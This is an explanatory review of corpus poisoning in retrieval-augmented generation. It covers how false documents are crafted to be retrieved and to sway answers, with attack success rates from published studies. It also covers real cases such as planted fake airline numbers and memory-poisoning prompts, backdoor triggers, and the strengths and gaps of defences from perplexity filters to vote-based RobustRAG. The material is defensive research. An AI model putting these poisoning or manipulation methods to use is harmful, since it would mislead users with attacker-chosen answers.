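# Detecting poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation: the early defences, their gaps, and what an automated pipeline needs

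## How retrieval works and how a corpus is poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system answers a question by fetching documents from a collection, the corpus, and giving them to a large language model along with the question. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Facebook introduced RAG in 2020. A language model on its own has only its training data, which goes out of date, and it sometimes makes up facts it doesn't have. A relevant document supplies the missing information, and the operator can update the corpus without retraining the model. Chatbots that search the web and company assistants that answer from internal files both work this way.

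The system's answer depends on the documents it retrieves, so anyone who can write to the corpus has some influence over the answer. Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents so that the system gives answers an attacker wants. Nobody can read every document in a corpus of millions, so researchers have been looking for ways to detect poisoning automatically.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into passages. Passage length is a compromise, because long passages bury their main point and short ones lose context. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The security literature mostly calls these passages "documents" or "texts", whatever their length.

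Now a user asks, "What is the name of the highest mountain?" (the example comes from Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*). The retriever, the component that finds matching documents, embeds the question and scores every document against it. The usual score is the dot product. If the question has the embedding $u$ and a document has the embedding $v$, the score is

$$s = u \cdot v = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_nv_n.$$

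With embeddings of only three numbers, a question at (2, 1, 0) and a page about Everest at (3, 1, 0) have a dot product of 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7. A bread recipe at (0, 1, 4) scores 1 against the same question. Some systems use cosine similarity instead, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

The retriever keeps the *k* highest-scoring documents, called the retrieved set, where *k* is often five. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares the question with each candidate more closely and reorders the candidates. The system then puts the retrieved documents and the question into one prompt, and the model answers "Everest".

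No step in this process checks whether the documents are true. The similarity score measures what a text is about, so a passage that names Fuji as the highest mountain can score as high as one that names Everest.

### What a poisoned document has to do

An attacker chooses a target question and a target answer, such as "Fuji". *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, February 2024), the starting point for most later work on detection, derived two conditions for the attacker's document. The retrieval condition is that the document must reach the retrieved set, since otherwise the model never receives it. Once retrieved, it must also move the model to the target answer, which is the generation condition. The paper treats this second condition as met if the model gives the target answer when the poisoned document is its only context.

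Their comparisons include documents that meet only one condition. On one dataset, texts that matched the question perfectly but made no false claim were always retrieved, but produced the target answer for only 3% of questions. Texts tuned to sway a model but not to attract the retriever were never retrieved. Plain disinformation, meaning a false passage on the right subject with nothing added to attract the retriever, succeeded for 57% to 100% of questions, depending on the dataset. Much of the danger therefore comes from documents that contain no technical trick for a detector to find.

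For the full attack, Zou and colleagues used three public question-answering datasets that are common in this field. Natural Questions consists of real search queries with a Wikipedia corpus. HotpotQA also draws on Wikipedia, but its questions require facts from more than one article. MS-MARCO pairs search queries with passages from the web. From each dataset they took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 supply a wrong answer to each, and inserted five poisoned documents per question. In this version, the attacker could not read the corpus or query the retriever or the model. Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions.

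| Dataset | Clean texts in corpus | Correct answers without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared as a string in the response, and they got similar figures when they read the responses themselves. None of the seven other models tested resisted the attack much better than PaLM 2, and the rate never fell below 88%.

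A large corpus offers almost no protection. When the same team built a chatbot on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded for at least 94% of questions. The poisoned documents only have to outscore the few clean ones relevant to one narrow question, however many others the corpus contains.

These rates describe a favourable case for the attacker. The model received five documents, and the five poisoned ones usually filled nearly all of those places, so it had little else to draw on. Zou and colleagues also tested the attack with a fixed number of poisoned documents among the five. With one, the attack succeeded for 44% to 54% of questions across the three datasets; with two, for 64% to 76%; with three, for 78% to 84%. With all five, it almost always succeeded. In the mountain example, a single passage for Fuji among four clean ones would have about an even chance of succeeding.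 A detector that removes four of the five poisoned documents therefore still leaves the attacker with roughly half of the successes.

These tests used models from 2023 in a simple setting. The same attack succeeded for 52% to 72% of questions against an agent that searched several times before answering. Zou and colleagues also tried several existing defences and judged them insufficient.

To poison a corpus, an attacker must first get a document into it. Zou and colleagues point to Wikipedia edits, fake news sites and company insiders as possible routes. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) object that such access is often unrealistic for a private or curated corpus, where the operator knows the sources and few people can write to them. Attackers can more easily add content to the open web. Zhang and colleagues studied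 three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report, and found that pages open to public contributions, such as Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved.

### Two neighbouring attacks

Corpus poisoning resembles training-data poisoning, and the similar names make the two easy to confuse. An attacker who poisons training data corrupts the examples used to train a model, and the damage ends up in the model's parameters. Corpus poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so if the operator finds and deletes the false document about Fuji, the system goes back to answering "Everest".

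Prompt injection is closer to corpus poisoning because it can also reach the model through retrieved documents. The attacker plants text that tells the model what to do, whereas a corpus poisoner plants a false statement about the world. Zou and colleagues adapted prompt injection to their setting and reached success rates of 62% to 93%. Injected commands are much easier to detect than false statements, because a command addressed to a language model looks out of place in an encyclopedia article, while a false sentence about a mountain does not. Earlier work had already detected such commands reliably.

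### Where a detector can sit

A detector can inspect a document as it enters the corpus. It then runs once per document, with no user waiting, and can use facts that a retrieval system often discards, such as who published the text and from which account. But it doesn't have the user's question, and a passage about Fuji may look harmless until someone asks about the highest mountain.

During retrieval, a detector can use the question and the similarity scores to look for documents that match one question suspiciously well or lie unusually close to one another. Between retrieval and generation, a filter can compare the claims in the five retrieved documents and remove any that look suspect. Each check adds some delay to every question.

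Tan and colleagues criticise existing defences for acting mostly before the model responds and often needing additional language models. Their own detector works during generation. It reads the activations, the numbers the model computes in its layers while processing the prompt, and uses them to judge whether poison is shaping the answer. This requires internal access to the model, which vendors of closed commercial models do not give their customers. Finally, a detector can run after the answer is finished, checking it against other evidence and tracing a wrong answer back to the documents responsible. Detection at this stage can show whether the poison worked, but the user may already have read the answer.

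### How to score a detector

Suppose that a researcher runs a detector on 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain poison. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean cases | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned cases that the detector flags, here 90/100 or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags, here 18/900 or 2%. Even at that rate, 18 of the 108 alarms are false, and this share rises as poisoned cases become rarer.

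Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. The operating point is that threshold together with the resulting miss rate and false-positive rate. A lower threshold might catch 97 of the poisoned cases but also flag 90 clean ones, raising the false-positive rate to 10%.

Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can be misleading, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may still miss more than half of the poisoned cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, which could be the highest rate an operator will tolerate.

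Two rates of 98% may also measure different things, because methods differ in what they count as a case. A document filter classifies documents, while Tan and colleagues classify answers, and their true-positive rate covers only attacks that changed the answer.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes perhaps the simplest live demonstration. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published an article on a personal website claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater, and within a day AI tools including ChatGPT were repeating it. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, though Google calls the change a clarification. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described criminals exploiting the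 same weakness by planting fake airline support numbers on websites and in reviews, so that AI search tools would send travellers to fraudulent call centres. Gizmodo named Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the tools at risk. Aurascape sells protection against such threats, so its account calls for some caution.

The best measurements concern advertising. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two promotional articles for a fictitious company from a Chinese marketing vendor. Starting from the accounts that published them, the team followed client names to map the wider network, and analysed 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles they classified as paid promotion. They then examined the pages that nine AI assistants cited when answering shoppers' questions. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages they could retrieve traced back to the network, depending on how strict the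 attribution was. Promotion can be true, and the upper figure includes genuine coverage of the clients. But a corpus poisoner would need the same means of publishing, and each article reads like an ordinary one. Tang and colleagues conclude that defenders need to examine accounts and platforms as well as content.

Chatbots can be exposed to false content without repeating it. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A well-known falsehood that many sources have rebutted is probably easier to debunk than a claim that appears only on the attacker's page.

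A related practice is to poison the memory that AI assistants and agents keep between conversations. A planted entry can affect answers weeks later, whereas the effect of an ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the session. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source. Many sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time. Security specialists interviewed for IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* say that attackers do not yet use the technique broadly, which is compatible with Microsoft's findings if marketers adopted it before criminals did.

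## The first checks: perplexity, duplicates, paraphrasing and wider retrieval

Zou and colleagues adapted four simple existing defences and tested them in the same paper as their attack. Two of these, perplexity filtering and paraphrasing, came from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks contain a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) found by automated search, which usually looks like gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) found that a perplexity filter caught nearly all of these jailbreaks. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model received it cut their success rate on one model, Vicuna, from 79% to 5%.

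The other two defences, removing duplicates and retrieving more documents, respond to features of corpus poisoning itself. Only perplexity filtering and duplicate removal are detectors, in that they flag particular documents. Paraphrasing is meant to keep poisoned documents from being retrieved, and wider retrieval is meant to bring in enough clean documents to outnumber them.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns each token a probability, given all the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities in one number. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, the usual definition is

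$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a sentence has four tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and −1.39, which average −1.39, so the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4. A text in which every token was one of four equally likely choices would have the same perplexity. If a nonsense token with a probability of 1/2048 replaces the third token and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 16. A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

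Zou and colleagues scored every clean text in each corpus and every poisoned text, then plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. Any threshold that caught most of the poisoned texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. In the Natural Questions corpus, even a 10% false-positive rate would mean flagging about 268,000 clean passages.

The filter failed because the poisoned documents were well written. Each contained only a false passage composed by GPT-4 and the target question, which is ordinary English. In the paper's second version of the attack, the attacker has a copy of the retriever and alters some tokens to improve the match with the question. Perplexity separated these documents from clean text slightly better, but still not well enough to be useful.

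Falsehood alone has little effect on perplexity. After "the highest mountain is", a model might give "Everest" a probability of 1/2 and "Fuji" a probability of 1/1000. In a 50-token passage, replacing "Everest" with "Fuji" raises the perplexity by only about 13% if nothing else changes, and perplexity varies far more than that between clean passages.

The paper reporting the original test names cl100k_base as the model that computed the perplexities, but cl100k_base is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities. Later tests with ordinary language models still support the conclusion. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a filter that used Llama-2-7B, with a threshold at the 90th percentile of perplexity in a random sample of clean texts. The filter missed all of the fluent poison on Natural Questions, 46% on HotpotQA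 and 56% on MS-MARCO. It also flagged 18% of the clean texts it examined on HotpotQA and 8% on MS-MARCO. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), which studies RAG systems that organise their corpus as a graph, reports an AUROC of 0.53 for poison written by GPT-4o, hardly better than chance. Poison from a Llama model was easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.68, but catching 80% of it meant flagging 60% of the clean text.

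Poisoned passages can be more fluent than the documents around them. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), clean passages from Natural Questions had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, because real corpora contain tables, fragments and odd formatting. The poisoned passages averaged 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A filter for high perplexity would remove messy but legitimate documents first. Filtering for low perplexity doesn't help much either, because on a set of financial texts it would have penalised the best legitimate passages.

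Results also depend on the corpus and on who wrote the poison. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that a perplexity threshold missed all of the original attack's passages for Natural Questions but only 6% of the poison they generated for a medical corpus.

### Duplicate removal

An attacker who inserts five documents for one question might insert the same text more than once. To find such duplicates, Zou and colleagues computed a SHA-256 hash of every text in the corpus and removed texts that shared a hash. A hash function converts a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code. Identical texts always get the same code, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Hashing can therefore quickly find exact copies among millions of documents without a language model.

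Filtering out duplicates by hash did not change the attack success rate or the amount of poison retrieved on any of the three datasets. GPT-4 had written the five passages for each question separately, with some randomness in its choice of words, so they differed. "Fuji is the highest mountain" and "The highest mountain is Fuji" mean the same thing but have different hashes.

An attacker can vary the wording of the five documents more easily than their meaning, because all five have to support the same false answer. Some later filters use embeddings to measure this similarity in meaning, which a hash cannot detect.

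### Paraphrasing the question

Zou and colleagues reasoned that rewording a question might stop it from matching the poisoned documents. If the system rewrote "What is the name of the highest mountain?" as "Which mountain is taller than all others?" before searching, a document written for the first question might not be retrieved for the second.

They used GPT-4 to write five paraphrases of each of the 100 target questions in each dataset. The system then searched the poisoned corpus with each paraphrase, retrieved five documents as usual and answered. The table gives the attack success rate and the average share of retrieved documents that were poisoned, before and after paraphrasing.

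| Dataset | Attack success, original question | Attack success, paraphrase | Poisoned share, original question | Poisoned share, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 87% | 96% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 79% | 89% | 70% |

Most of the poisoned documents still reached the model, because embeddings reflect meaning and a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the question. A paraphrase different enough to avoid retrieving them would probably also miss many of the relevant clean documents. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell by six points even though every retrieved document was still poisoned, so the new wording must also have slightly affected how the model answered.

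*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later found that, with GPT-4o-mini answering, the same attack succeeded for 62% of Natural Questions targets both with and without paraphrasing. The perplexity filter lowered the rate only to 60%.

Paraphrasing can also change whether a system answers a question adequately when there is no attack. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) found that, depending on the model, 5% to 14% of questions lost an adequate answer and 6% to 10% gained one. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo was given a question about why people celebrate the Holi festival "in hindi" and translated it into Hindi instead of rewording it. The answering model then explained Passover. Each paraphrase also requires an extra call to a language model, which adds delay and expense to every question.

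An operator could paraphrase the documents instead of the question. Zou and colleagues ruled this out because paraphrasing millions of texts would take too much computation. Paraphrasing the documents would also be unlikely to stop disinformation, since an accurate paraphrase of a false passage about Fuji makes the same false claim.

### Retrieving more documents

The fourth defence, which the paper calls knowledge expansion, raises *k*, the number of documents retrieved. At *k* = 50, the five poisoned documents for a question make up only 10% of the retrieved set, and the model can use the other 45.

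Wider retrieval helped more than the other three defences. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate dropped from 99% to 41%, and to 43% for the version of the attack tuned to the retriever. But those rates are still a serious problem, and the defence assumes that the attacker inserts only five documents. When Zou and colleagues kept *k* at 50 and inserted more poisoned documents, the success rate rose again.

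The defence performed worse in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 50 questions per dataset. The attack had already worked on all of these questions at *k* = 5, so its success rate starts at 100%.

| Dataset | Attack success, *k* = 10 | Attack success, *k* = 20 | Attack success, *k* = 50 | Correct answers, *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
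| Natural Questions | 84% | 78% | 72% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 82% | 84% | 82% | 14% |
| MS-MARCO | 72% | 64% | 56% | 36% |

On HotpotQA, going from 10 documents to 50 made no difference. The last column also shows that some questions did not get a correct answer even when the attack failed.

Dilution works only if the extra documents give the correct answer. According to *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, most of the Natural Questions targets had just one document with the correct answer among their top five, and raising *k* mainly added irrelevant text. Forty-five passages about mountaineering, volcanoes and Japanese tourism do little to contradict five passages that name Fuji as the highest mountain. The benchmark also includes versions of the corpus with many more documents that give the correct answer. With *k* still at 5, the attack's success rate on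 Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% and, in the largest version, to 3%. The added documents pushed some poisoned documents out of the retrieved set and contradicted those that remained. Subjects that many reliable sources cover therefore have some natural protection, which an operator cannot give to obscure subjects by changing *k*.

Other attacks weaken the case for dilution further. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports high success rates with only about 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned. In *UniC-RAG* (2025), widening retrieval to 30 to 50 documents increased the chance of retrieving poisoned ones, because each poisoned document targets many questions and a corpus may hold dozens that are relevant to any one question.

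Every extra document also makes the prompt longer. With passages of 100 words, a common length, retrieving 50 documents instead of 5 increases the retrieved text from 500 words to 5,000. The operator pays to process the extra text for every question, although attackers probably target very few questions.

### Where perplexity still helps

All four defences rely on conditions that fluent false documents need not meet. Perplexity filtering detects only garbled text, and hashing detects only exact copies. Paraphrasing helps only if a document depends on the precise wording of a question, and wider retrieval helps only if true documents on the subject are plentiful and poisoned ones are scarce. The original attack, in which a language model wrote several plausible passages on a narrow subject, got past all four without being adapted to them.

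Paraphrasing and wider retrieval also do not alert the operator to an attack. Even when they prevent a wrong answer, the false document stays in the corpus, where another question may retrieve it.

Perplexity is much more useful against attackers who build their text token by token with an optimiser, as the attackers in the jailbreak research did. Shafran and colleagues studied "blocker" documents, which make a RAG system refuse to answer a question. Their method searches for tokens that cause a refusal and doesn't require the text to read naturally. About 680 blockers had an average perplexity of 290.64, against 15.93 for 250 clean documents. The paper gives an AUROC of 0.05, which is equivalent to 0.95 with the two classes swapped. In *MIRAGE* (2025), documents from one token optimiser had a median log-perplexity of nearly 5 (a perplexity of roughly 150), while fluent poison and clean texts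 both had a median of about 1 (roughly 3).

Paraphrasing the question also works better against text of this kind. With the original wording, blockers stopped Llama-2-7B from answering 66% of questions. After paraphrasing, this fell to 10%, although the retriever still returned the blocker for 68% of the paraphrases. The optimised tokens had worked only in combination with the exact question, whereas a plain false statement, such as one about a mountain, doesn't depend on the question's exact wording.

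Documents that mix optimised tokens with fluent prose are harder for a perplexity filter to catch, because the average over the whole text can hide a short garbled stretch. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests the version of the original attack that produces such documents by tuning part of each one to the retriever. The filter with the 90% threshold missed all of these documents on Natural Questions. It caught them all on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, but also flagged 80% and 72% of the clean texts it examined. Jain and colleagues had tried to solve the same problem in prompts by scoring short windows of text separately. In their tests, windows of ten tokens were harder to evade than a single score for the whole prompt, but they raised the average false-positive rate on ordinary prompts from about 6% to 9%. Later document filters also compare parts of a document.

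Rejecting that many legitimate texts would be unacceptable in most systems. Jain and colleagues suggest passing high-perplexity prompts to further checks instead of discarding them. This could also work for a corpus, since an operator can score each document once, when it arrives, and hold back those with the highest perplexity for closer inspection.

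## Defences that tolerate poison and detectors borrowed from other problems

By late 2024, operators worried about fluent false documents had options beyond the four simple checks. Some researchers accepted that poison would sometimes reach the model and tried to get a correct answer anyway. Others had built detectors for related problems, such as tampered models and made-up facts, that might also work on poisoned retrieval. Tan and colleagues compared five of these detectors with their own, RevPRAG. They argued that few methods for detecting corpus poisoning existed, a claim their results only partly support.

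### Answering by vote

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt, where a single false one can sway the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the documents apart. In the basic version, the model receives one document at a time and either answers the question from it or replies that it doesn't know, so a poisoned document can corrupt only its own answer. The system then combines the answers.

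The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves five documents about the highest mountain, and every clean one names Everest.

| Poisoned documents | Votes for Everest | Votes for Fuji | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Everest |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Fuji |

More generally, let $k'$ be the number of poisoned documents, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes that the clean documents give to the leading answer and the runner-up. The attacker can do no better than add all $k'$ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is safe if

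$$v_1 - v_2 > k'.$$

With one poisoned document, the clean margin is 4 − 0 = 4, which is more than 1. With three, the margin is only 2, and the attacker wins.

The example is a favourable case for the defence, because clean documents are often irrelevant to the question. If only one of the four clean documents names Everest and the other three are irrelevant, the margin is 1 and a single poisoned document can force a tie. The benchmark discussed earlier suggests this is common on Natural Questions. When poisoned documents fill nearly all five places, as they usually did in the original attack, there is no clean majority to protect.

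Voting also needs a way to recognise that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords alone. In the main tests on short questions, with ten retrieved documents, a keyword normally had to appear in at least two answers, so one poisoned document could not get "Fuji" through by itself. But the threshold falls when many documents yield "I don't know". With five or fewer real answers, one appearance is enough, and the model has to choose between "Everest" and "Fuji".

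Another version combines the answers token by token. At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities from each document separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the documents. No probability can exceed 1, so a single document can raise a token's total by at most 1.

### What the certificate guarantees

Because each document has limited influence, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the system will answer some questions correctly even under attacks that nobody has tried yet. Their certification procedure takes a test question, its clean retrieved documents and its correct answer, and works out every response the system could give if an attacker inserted up to $k'$ documents. The inserted documents may say anything and appear in any position, and the attacker may know exactly how the defence works. A question is certified if every possible response is correct.

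With one poisoned document among ten, the procedure certified 26% to 36% of Natural Questions, depending on the model and the version of RobustRAG. Without an attack, the same systems answered 53% to 62% correctly, so the guarantee covers roughly half of the questions they can answer. On multiple-choice questions, where a plain vote works, it covers about 70%. The guarantee covers no questions when half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.

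The certificate describes performance on a benchmark. Computing it requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so users cannot rely on it to check whether an answer they receive is safe.

RobustRAG does much better against real poison than its guarantee. With Mistral-7B answering and one of ten documents poisoned, the original attack succeeded on 37% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset without a defence, and on 12% or 7% with the two versions of RobustRAG. On a second dataset, RealtimeQA, the rate fell from 80% to 15% or 11%.

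RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The delay does not grow tenfold with ten prompts because ten short prompts take far less time than ten long ones. RobustRAG also has trouble with questions that need facts from two articles, since neither article can answer them alone. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. Putting several documents in each group should help, and groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy in one test. However, each poisoned document then spoils a larger share of the vote.

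### Explanations, embeddings and attention

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) address the milder problem of retrieved documents that are irrelevant or simply mistaken. They give a model training questions with the retrieved documents and correct answers, and have it explain which documents help and how they lead to the answer. These explanations then serve as prompt examples or training data that teach the model to write a similar explanation before it answers a new question. Across five benchmarks, the method beat the best earlier one by an average of 8.3% in relative terms. But an attacker writes a poisoned document to look like the most helpful one available, and the model may write an explanation that supports it.

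Several members of the RevPRAG team have since taken up the voting idea in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to embeddings before the model answers. The system retrieves eight documents and forms every possible group of three, 56 in all. It then finds the most typical group, the one at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups. Finally, it averages the embeddings of that group's three documents, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the average to the model in place of the text.

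The method needs most groups to be free of poison. One poisoned document among eight leaves

$$\binom{7}{3} = 35$$

clean groups out of 56, which is a majority. Two leave only 20, and the guarantee lapses. Retrieving more documents raises the limit slowly: with twelve, the majority survives two poisoned documents but not three.

This guarantee is also weaker in kind than RobustRAG's, because it limits the angle by which poison can shift the embedding of the chosen group but doesn't directly guarantee that the answer is right. On Natural Questions under the original attack, the limit averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) with Vicuna-7B. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so a limit of 100 degrees would allow a complete change of subject.

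In practice, the method blocked nearly all attacks in which one of eight documents was poisoned. The paper compares it with the two older defences, using Mistral-7B as the answering model.

| Defence | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: attack success | MS-MARCO: correct | MS-MARCO: attack success | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46% | 33% | 18% | 17% | 48% |
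| InstructRAG | 26% | 13% | 23% | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 66% | 9% | 66% | 12% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 63% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

Blocking the attacker's target answer is evidently easier than recovering the true one. PRA-RAG had by far the lowest attack success rates, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers on all three datasets, by 19 points on HotpotQA. InstructRAG lowered attack success rates without giving users many more correct answers.

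The paper also presents PRA-RAG as much faster than RobustRAG, at about 6 seconds per question against 27. Xiang and colleagues measured less than 2 seconds for RobustRAG on short questions, also with Mistral-7B, so the comparison probably reflects the two set-ups more than the methods.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents SDAG, a defence that works inside the model by blocking attention between retrieved documents. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Without SDAG, a false passage about Fuji can affect how the model represents a later, clean passage about Everest. The question and the answer can still draw on all the documents, so the model can still combine facts from different sources.

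With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one poisoned document among five, SDAG cut the attack success rate from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions and from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on Natural Questions and from 15% to 23% on HotpotQA. With two poisoned documents among five, SDAG cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 52% to 39%, but accuracy did not improve. SDAG works better when combined with a filter that first removes suspect documents. With three poisoned documents among ten, the attack succeeded for 43% of questions under SDAG alone, 20% under the filter alone and 14% under both.

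SDAG needs no extra model calls, but the operator must control the model's attention, which rules out closed commercial models. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, until the team briefly retrained the model to work with the restriction.

Dekel and colleagues also found that poison works better when its embedding lies close to those of the clean documents. Against SDAG on Natural Questions, the closest poisoned documents succeeded for 23% of questions and the most distant for 15%. This is a problem for PRA-RAG, because the argument that it selects a clean group assumes that groups containing poison lie apart from the clean ones.

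Like paraphrasing and wider retrieval, any of these defences can stop an attack completely without alerting the operator. If four documents name Everest and one names Fuji, RobustRAG answers "Everest" and discards the Fuji vote. An operator could log such disagreements, but honest sources also disagree, and old pages contradict new ones, so someone would still have to separate poison from ordinary error. SDAG produces no votes to log. Without an alert, the operator cannot block the account that added the document or warn users who got a wrong answer earlier.

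### Five detectors built for other tasks

Two of the detectors that Tan and colleagues tested come from research on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf".

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) looks for backdoors by having the model write out its reasoning and checking whether that reasoning supports the original answer. A model with a backdoor might choose option C whatever the question is, so its reasoning tends not to support its answer. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and a user without technical training can apply it. It seems poorly suited to corpus poisoning, though, because reasoning based on a false passage about Fuji would support the answer "Fuji".

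*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces masking-differential prompting (MDP), which replaces random words in the input with blanks and measures how much the model's output varies. Blanking out the trigger switches the backdoor off, so the output varies more for inputs with a trigger than for clean ones. MDP is designed for classifying single sentences, with only 16 labelled examples per class as reference points. On one such task with a rare word as the trigger, it missed under 2% of the triggered sentences and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean ones. In RAG, a correct answer may also depend on a single word. If the blank falls on "Everest" in the only passage that names it, the output will change even without an attack.

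*LLM Factoscope* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2023) detects hallucinations, the false statements that a model produces from its own faulty knowledge. At the last token of the prompt, it records the model's activations in every layer. It also decodes each layer to find the most probable next tokens, their probabilities, and the rank of the eventual answer. In the examples He and colleagues examined, a correct answer reached first place some layers before the end and stayed there, while a wrong answer's rank fluctuated until the late layers. Four small neural networks process these signals and combine them into one embedding, and the detector gives each new case the label of the nearest known example.

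Factoscope reached 96% to 98% accuracy on six models, using questions from a collection of about 247,000 facts. When He and colleagues left one kind of fact at a time out of its training data, such as which author wrote which book, average accuracy on the missing kind fell to between 67% and 88%, depending on the model. They advise training the detector on the kind of material it will be used on.

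The last two detectors use an extra model to judge whether the retrieved documents are accurate. One is a misinformation classifier that Tan and colleagues took from *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan and colleagues, 2023). It is based on RoBERTa, a small language model often trained to sort texts into categories. The other is Discern-and-Answer (Hong and colleagues, 2024), which either trains a separate model to pick out false documents or prompts a large language model to do so. Of the five detectors, it comes closest to addressing corpus poisoning, because Hong and colleagues designed it for retrieved documents that contain false information.

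### The comparison with RevPRAG

Tan and colleagues ran all five detectors on a RAG system with Llama3-8B, using poisoned documents made with Zou and colleagues' method. In the table, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate.

| Detector | Natural Questions: TPR | Natural Questions: FPR | HotpotQA: TPR | HotpotQA: FPR | MS-MARCO: TPR | MS-MARCO: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
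| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 48.8% | 14.6% | 19.4% | 25.0% | 77.1% | 2.7% |
| MDP | 94.6% | 10.8% | 88.6% | 37.2% | 98.6% | 18.1% |
| LLM Factoscope | 94.9% | 3.3% | 93.9% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 2.8% |
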